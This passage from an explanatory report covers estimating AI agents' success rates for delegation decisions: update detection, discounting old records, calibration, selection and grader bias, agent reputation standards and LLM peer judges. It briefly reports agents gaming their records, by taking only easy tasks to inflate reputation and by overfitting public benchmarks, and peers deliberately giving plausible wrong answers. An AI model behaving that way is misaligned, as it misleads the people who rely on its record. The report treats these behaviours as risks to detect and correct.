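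Stability Monitor may have detected quantization immediately because its task was easier. It pooled hundreds of answers to the same prompts and compared one server with itself, whereas the classifiers had to classify each answer separately. Comparing an endpoint's answers with its own earlier answers is usually enough for a program that mainly needs to check whether its records are still valid.

### Whether reliability rose or fell

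An alarm shows that a model's outputs have changed, but not whether the agent has become better or worse at its work. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text. The effect of quantization, for example, can vary widely. In tests by Cai and colleagues, quantizing Llama-3-70B lowered its score on the MMLU exam from 78.2% to 77.8%. The smaller Llama-3-8B lost half a point on MMLU, but its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, a loss of about a quarter of its correct answers.

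An agent can also change without setting off an alarm. A fingerprint of the model's API would have missed all three changes to Claude Code. A program could instead send the fixed prompts through the whole agent, at greater cost. Even then, short prompts would have missed a bug that affected only sessions left idle for an hour.

Task outcomes measure reliability directly, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the program needs about

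(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² = 196

records before the change and as many after it. A fall to 70% takes only about 60 on each side, but a fall to 87% takes nearly 1,800. Even if the program knew the old rate of 90% exactly, it would need about 85 new records to detect a fall to 80%.

These numbers apply to each context separately. With eight task types, the program would need about 1,600 new records to check for a ten-point fall in each type. An agent that handled 100 tasks a month would take 16 months to produce them, while Chauvin and colleagues' average implies a suspected change about every 14 months.

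A fixed test set can shorten the wait. If the program runs the same tasks before and after an update, differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out, leaving only the variation between runs of the same task. In the Princeton results, that was about 41% of the total variation for the median agent. At that share, about 80 runs before the update and 80 after (for instance, five runs of each of 16 tasks) would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. The program can do the first 80 runs in advance.

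The result then applies to those 16 tasks, and the update may affect performance on other tasks differently. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran before releasing their changes missed the problems, even though both companies had far more tests than most users could run. A program should therefore choose test tasks from its own past work. If that work includes tasks that take many steps or resume after a pause, the test set should include some of them. The program should also replace any task that the agent always fails, because it can't reveal a further decline.

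### How much the old records should count

Suppose an agent succeeded on 90 of 100 tasks before a change and 12 of 20 after it. The program can multiply every old record by a discount δ (delta) between 0 and 1. With the flat prior used earlier, the estimate is

(1 + 90δ + 12) / (2 + 100δ + 20).

At δ = 1, the program treats the agent as unchanged, and at δ = 0 it discards the old records and starts again. At δ = 0.2, the 100 old records count as 20.

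| δ | Estimate | 95% credible interval | Probability of exactly 12 new successes, forecast from the discounted old records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.86 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.38 to 0.78 | 0.048 |

The last column helps with choosing δ. With the old records at full weight (δ = 1), the forecast would have been about 18 successes in 20, and the probability of 12 would have been only 0.002. Ignoring the old records (δ = 0) makes 12 successes more than twenty times as likely, so the results favor a low δ. If the agent had succeeded on 18 of the 20 tasks, the probability of that result would have been 0.26 at δ = 1 and 0.048 at δ = 0, and the program should have kept its old records.

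As with evidence borrowed from other contexts, a very large number of old records can outweigh the new ones even at a small δ, so the program can also cap the old records' total weight.

Using one δ for every context can be a mistake, because an update may help with one type of task and hurt with another. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 got better at questions that require combining several facts and worse at identifying primes, while GPT-3.5 did the opposite. In a July 2023 statement quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project, OpenAI said that most measures had improved but performance on some tasks might get worse.

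Take agent A, with 48 successes on 50 spreadsheets and 32 on 50 contracts. After an update, the program runs 20 test tasks of each type, similar to its ordinary work, and the agent succeeds on 19 spreadsheets and 5 contracts. Counting the test results as new records gives these estimates:

| Task type | Estimate at δ = 1 | Estimate at δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Contracts | 0.53 | 0.27 |

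Keeping all the old records would make the agent look about twice as good at contracts as its new results suggest. Discarding them all would waste 50 useful spreadsheet records and widen the spreadsheet interval from 0.88–0.98 to 0.76–0.99. The program should keep the spreadsheet records and discount the contract records heavily, because the test results favor a separate choice for each type. The probability of nineteen spreadsheet successes is 0.32 if the old records count fully (δ = 1) and 0.048 if they are discarded (δ = 0). For five contract successes, the corresponding probabilities are 0.002 and 0.048.

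If the test tasks are harder than ordinary work, comparing the results with ordinary records would make the agent seem to have declined even if it hadn't. The program should instead choose δ by comparing new test results with earlier results on the same test set, then apply that δ to its ordinary records.

Between an alarm and the first test results, the program can set a low δ everywhere, which widens the intervals without assuming that the agent has become worse. If it has no alarm, it can gradually reduce the weight of old evidence, as RAPS does.

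Discounted records are still worth storing, with their dates, because providers sometimes reverse a change. When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025, records from before the update applied to the current model again, and records from the few days in between stopped applying. A program could reverse the weights only if it had stored the date of each record instead of just running counts.

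## Testing the estimate and deciding whether to delegate

The methods described so far can estimate different success rates for the same agent and task. To find out which method is most accurate, a program can use each one to forecast the agent's chance of success on every new task before the agent starts it. Old records make a weaker test, because the program has probably used them to choose its contexts, features or weights. Forecasting new tasks also tests how each method handles changes in the model and the task mix as they happen.

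For each task, the program stores the forecasts, waits for the outcome, scores the forecasts and only then adds the outcome to its records. The usual score is the Brier score, which is the average of (forecast − outcome)² used earlier to compare ways of grouping tasks. Lower is better. If the true chance of success is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

No forecast can reduce the first term, which comes from luck in the outcome. The second term is zero only when q equals p, so exaggerating never improves the expected score. Exaggerating could improve the score if the program instead averaged the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, that average is 0.32 for an honest forecast of 0.8 and 0.20 for a forecast of 1.

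A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Always forecasting an agent's overall success rate would score 0.048 for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time and 0.25 for one that succeeds half the time. This pooled estimate is a good baseline because it uses no information about the task. For the earlier agent, with success rates of 80% on type A and 25% on type B, the pooled forecast of 0.69 scored 0.214 and forecasts by type scored 0.166.

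The comparison needs a fair number of tasks. Over 20 tasks, that difference of 0.048 has a standard error of about 0.045, so the pooled forecast could easily score better by chance. Over 100 tasks, the standard error is about 0.020.

### Calibration within contexts

The pooled forecast of 0.69 is perfectly calibrated overall, because the agent succeeds on 69% of its tasks. The errors show up only when the program counts each type separately:

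| Tasks | Successes expected at 0.69 | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of type A | 55.2 | 64 |
| 20 of type B | 13.8 | 5 |
| All 100 | 69 | 69 |

The forecast is 8.8 successes too low on type A and 8.8 too high on type B, so the errors cancel in the total. If the true success rate on type B were 0.69, the number of successes in 20 tasks would typically vary by about two by chance, so a shortfall of 8.8 is strong evidence that the forecast is wrong there.

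Checking groups that the forecast didn't use, such as long documents or one client's requests, is also worthwhile. If the forecasts for contracts are accurate on average but too high for long ones, document length may be a useful feature to add.

### The success rate at which delegation pays

Suppose a correct result is worth 10, a failure costs 20, and not delegating is worth 0. At a success rate of θ, delegating a task is worth

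10θ − 20(1 − θ) = 30θ − 20

on average, which is positive when θ is above two-thirds. With a gain of G and a loss of L, the threshold is L / (G + L).

The pooled estimate of 0.69 is just above the threshold, so a program that relied on it would delegate everything and gain 70 per hundred tasks. The 80 type A tasks gain 4 each, for a total of 320, while the 20 type B tasks lose 12.5 each, for a total of 250. Delegating only type A would gain 320.

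More accurate forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. If the agent succeeded on 70% of type B tasks, forecasts by type would still have a better Brier score than the pooled forecast, but the program would delegate both types whichever forecasts it used.

The threshold also depends on the alternatives. If a person could do the task at a net value of 4, delegation would have to be worth more than 4 instead of more than 0, and the threshold would rise to 24/30, or 80%. Checking the result can lower the threshold. Suppose a check costs 2 and catches every failure before it does any damage (a real check would miss some). Delegating is then worth 10θ − 2, which is positive above 20%, so even type B becomes slightly profitable. For type A, the check raises the value of each task from 4 to 6. The check is worthwhile unless the agent succeeds more than 90% of the time.

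*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposed framework from Google DeepMind, also considers the overhead of delegating, which includes negotiation, contracts and verification. It suggests skipping this process for short, low-stakes tasks with a fairly certain outcome, because the overhead could outweigh the value of the task.

### When to use the lower credible bound

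For a single task with these payoffs, only the posterior mean matters, because 30θ − 20 is linear in θ. Agent C, which completed all 3 of its tasks, has a beta estimate of 0.80 and is worth 4.0 per task. Agent A, with 80 successes in 100, is worth 3.8. But C has a 20% probability of a true success rate below the break-even rate of two-thirds, compared with less than 1% for A.

That difference matters if the program is about to give one agent a thousand tasks without reviewing results along the way, because a wrong estimate would affect all of them. A cautious rule is to delegate only if the lower end of the 95% credible interval is above the threshold. A passes with 0.71 and C fails with 0.40.

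The cautious rule makes sense when a large total loss would be disproportionately harmful, when failures can't be undone, or when the program has promised someone a maximum error rate. It also helps when choosing among many agents with short records, since the one with the highest estimate has probably been lucky. But it shuts out newcomers. An agent that starts from a flat prior needs nine successes in a row before its lower bound passes two-thirds, and it can't get them if nobody delegates to it.

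### When a trial task is worth its cost

A trial can solve this problem. Suppose a new agent has no records, so its estimate is 0.5 and delegating to it would lose 5 per task. The program can give it an old task with a known answer, at a cost of 5. One success raises the estimate to 2/3, at which delegating only breaks even. A second raises it to 0.75, and delegating then gains 2.5 per task.

Under the flat prior, the chance of two successes is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. If the program stops at the first failure, it runs 1.5 trials on average, at a cost of 7.5. The expected gain from N later tasks is N × 2.5 / 3, so the trials are worthwhile if more than nine tasks are waiting. This calculation slightly understates the value of the trials, because the program could still drop the agent if it began to fail.

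A trial is useful only if its result could change the decision. One more failure would lower agent A's estimate from 0.794 to 0.786, which is still far above the threshold, so A would be worth testing again only if something had changed, such as the model.

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, also recommends sending an unfamiliar agent a task with a known answer. Good test tasks take a lot of work to design, and having every user repeat them is wasteful, so Mittal suggests that independent evaluators publish signed results that others can reproduce. However, *AgentReputation* warns that agents can overfit to public benchmarks and pass them without real competence. Private tasks from the program's own past work are less vulnerable to this problem.

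### Misleading records

Every estimate so far assumes that the records are representative and correctly graded. But people choose which tasks to delegate and which results to check, which can skew the records, and they can grade results wrongly. Collecting more records in the same way doesn't correct any of these errors.

People tend to delegate tasks that they expect to go well. Suppose half of all contracts are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 40% success rate. A manager who can tell them apart delegates 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, but doesn't record which were which. Out of 1,000 contracts, the agent gets 450 easy ones and 50 hard ones, and succeeds on 405 + 20 = 425 of the 500. The recorded success rate is therefore 85%, but the rate over all contracts would be 65%. If each success gains 10 and each failure loses 20, the recorded rate implies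 an average gain of 5.5 per contract, but delegating every contract would lose an average of 0.5.

Agents can produce the same bias. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

The simplest fix is to record what the manager saw, so that easy and hard contracts become separate contexts. If that isn't possible, the program can record its probability of delegating each task and weight each outcome by 1 divided by that probability. In the example, the weighted number of successes is 405/0.9 + 20/0.1 = 650 out of a weighted total of 1,000, which recovers the true 65%. The estimate is less precise than it looks, because the 50 hard contracts carry half the weight.

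Weighting can't help with tasks that the manager never delegates, so the program needs to assign some tasks at random, regardless of its estimates. This also keeps early failures from ruling out an agent permanently. An agent that fails its first two contracts has an estimate of 0.25, and if the program then stops sending it contracts, there will be no new results to show whether the agent was unlucky or has since improved. Each hard contract assigned at random loses 8 on average. A program can reduce that loss by using low-stakes tasks, or by having a person do the same task and using the agent's version only for comparison.

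Unchecked outcomes can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 tasks right. Users complain about 15 of the 30 failures, confirm 20 of the successes and don't respond to the other 65 results. If the program counts silence as success, it records a success rate of 85%. If it drops the unchecked tasks, it records 20 of 35, or 57%. Checking a random sample of the 65 can correct this bias. About 77% of the sample should be correct, which gives an estimated total of 20 + 0.77 × 65 ≈ 70 successes, matching the true number.

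Graders also make mistakes. If a grader passes a share a of correct results and a share b of wrong ones, the success rate in the records is

aθ + b(1 − θ).

If the grader passes 95% of correct results (a = 0.95) and 30% of wrong ones (b = 0.30), type A's true rate of 80% appears as 82%, but type B's true rate of 25% appears as 46%. A lenient grader distorts the estimate most where the agent fails most often, because there are more wrong results to pass. A forward test wouldn't detect this if the same grader supplied the outcomes, because a forecast of 0.46 for type B would look calibrated.

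The repair is an audit in which a more careful reviewer grades a random sample of the same results. This gives estimates of a and b, and the program can then recover the true rate as

(recorded rate − b) / (a − b).

For type B, the corrected rate is (0.4625 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.25. The audit has to include enough wrong results to estimate b well. If the grader had passed 6 of only 20 wrong results, the 95% interval for b would run from about 0.15 to 0.52, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.39. The program should also audit each important context separately, because a grader that is accurate on spreadsheets may be lenient on contracts.

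Adding more graders can't reliably replace an audit. Mittal notes that agents with shared training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, so a large majority can be confidently wrong together. The same would apply to a panel of language-model graders.

### Proposals for shared reputation

A program with few records of its own may use records that others collected, but all of the same problems apply to those records.

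Tomašev and colleagues distinguish an agent's reputation, its public and verifiable history, from trust, a private threshold that each delegator sets for the task. An agent can therefore have a good reputation and still fall short for a high-stakes task, just as an estimate of 75% is enough for a threshold of two-thirds but not for one of 95%. Instead of a single score, they suggest a portfolio of signed credentials, each issued by another party for a specific skill, such as translating legal documents. A program could use such a credential in its own estimate if the credential included the numbers of successes and failures, how they were checked and the version of the agent.

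*AgentReputation* comes closer to specifying a usable record. Each entry identifies the agent and task, and includes the outcome, the method and strength of verification, the time and any later dispute. Within each kind of work, recent and strongly verified results get more weight.

Its main example is an audit of a financial contract that handles $10 million. One agent has a long record of debugging and 10 security tasks checked by automated scanners. The other has completed 30 security tasks, and expert reviewers judged 85% of them successful. The system favors the second agent. This seems right, but that agent's beta estimate is only 0.83, with a lower bound of about 0.68. If missing a flaw could lose most of the $10 million, the threshold for delegating would be far higher than that, and it might be sensible to use neither agent without an expert's review.

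Giving weakly verified results less weight doesn't correct their bias. If a scanner passes 30% of bad audits, its records overstate an agent's success rate, and a lower weight only reduces how much that bias affects the total. *AgentReputation* ranks methods of verification from weakest to strongest but leaves open how to measure their strength. It does recommend assigning verifiers at random, to make collusion harder, and tracking each verifier's reliability. Those reliability records could supply the error rates needed to correct the bias.

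The records in *AgentReputation* include a time but no model version, so a user would need to learn an update's date from another source to separate the results before and after it. In Mittal's proposal, an agent would publish the version of its underlying model along with, for example, a success rate of 0.91 on a named benchmark, a warning that accuracy falls on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens, and an expiry date. A change of version would cancel the earlier evidence and require new tests. This rule would discard good evidence about any kind of task that the update didn't affect, and it would miss an unannounced update unless someone detected it.

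None of these three proposals has been tested in a working market, so there is no evidence yet on how much they would improve decisions.

### What deployed standards record

The standards already in use store much less. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is an open standard that lets agents find and call one another. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes what it does and how to reach it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports that version 1.0 defines 14 fields, eight of them required. They include a name, a description, a version and a list of skills, but none is for a success rate or the underlying model.

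The skills listed on an agent's card are the closest thing it has to task types. For each skill, the provider writes a name, a description and optional tags and examples. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes skills as behaviors at which the agent is likely to succeed, but the card has no field for the probability of success. The version number is for the agent, and a provider could replace the model without changing that number.

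A provider can sign its card, which helps to show where the card came from and that nobody has altered it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that a signature doesn't make the claims true. They class unsupported figures, such as "94.7% accuracy" in a card's description, as a way of manipulating an agent's ranking. Public cards are still rare. A scan of 36.1 million internet domains found 310.

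ERC-8004 is a standard for keeping public registries of agents, and of feedback about them, on blockchains such as Ethereum. It was still a proposed standard in October 2026, although its contracts had been live on Ethereum since January, according to *AgentValve* (2026). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied about 155,000 feedback records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Each record stores a number and up to two free-form tags, such as "successRate" or "uptime". It can also link to a separate file that names the skill, task or tool involved and includes proof of payment.

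Ethereum's *ERC 8004* standard has a place for the task type, but users hardly ever fill it in. Between 98.7% and 100% of the records on each blockchain had neither a link to a task nor proof of payment. An earlier draft of the standard lists optional fields for skill, context and task, but none for the model version. Users could add one, since the draft allows extra fields, but other programs wouldn't be set up to read it.

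The scores are hard to compare. On Ethereum, scores tagged "review" had a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, apparently because some users rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100. Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed unit and range for each tag, and a link from each record to a verifiable task or payment. Those changes would make the feedback much more useful, though each record would still need to include the model version.

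There are also very few records to divide by context. Rated agents averaged 2.0 records on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. One more perfect rating, which cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents, was enough to raise the median agent's average score to 90. A program would learn more about a typical agent by giving it two trial tasks than by looking at its public score.

### Language models as judges of other agents

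A coordinating agent could also judge a peer by reading its past work instead of calculating an estimate. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this. They gave a model several earlier questions with each peer's answers, then had it answer a new question after showing it the peers' answers to that question.

In the first experiments, one peer was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained two small models by rewarding correct final answers, then swapped the peers' roles on the new question only. A model that relied on the peers' history should have done much worse after the swap. When the peers explained their reasoning, the swap changed accuracy by between −5.4 and +2.7 percentage points. The models had mostly learned to judge the peers' current answers and hardly used the history.

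The researchers then split the job into two stages. The model first reads only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then answers the new question using the profiles and the peers' answers to that question, without the history. With an extra reward for naming the reliable peer, one of the small models improved from 73.0% to 81.1% on mathematics problems and from 75.7% to 89.2% on programming problems, in tests where peers gave answers without reasoning.

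Larger models could use the two stages without extra training. Given four peers and five earlier questions, the strongest models identified the reliable peer more than 85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The benefit was clearest when three peers deliberately gave plausible but wrong answers. In that setting, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on science questions rose from 90% without the history to 100% with the two stages, a gain of four questions out of 40. The gains were smaller when the peers were trying to help, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 85%. The reliable peer in that test was also Gemini 3 Flash, so it probably had little to add.

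Relying on history also made the models vulnerable to changes in a peer. When the researchers repeated the swap with the two-stage method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. An unannounced update that made a trusted agent worse could have a similar effect.

The study measured whether a model could pick out the best peer, not whether it could estimate a probability of success. If the program already has grades for the past answers, counting successes and failures is enough to find the reliable peer in the test with deceptive peers. Five successes in five attempts give a beta estimate of 0.86 and five failures give 0.14, so the reliable peer would always have the highest estimate. A language model is more useful when nobody has graded the past answers, but it then also acts as the grader, and its grades need the same audits as any other grader's.

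The experiments also didn't vary the peers' skill by type of task, since one peer was meant to be the strongest throughout. They therefore don't show whether a language model reading agent A's history would notice that A is much better at spreadsheets than at contracts.
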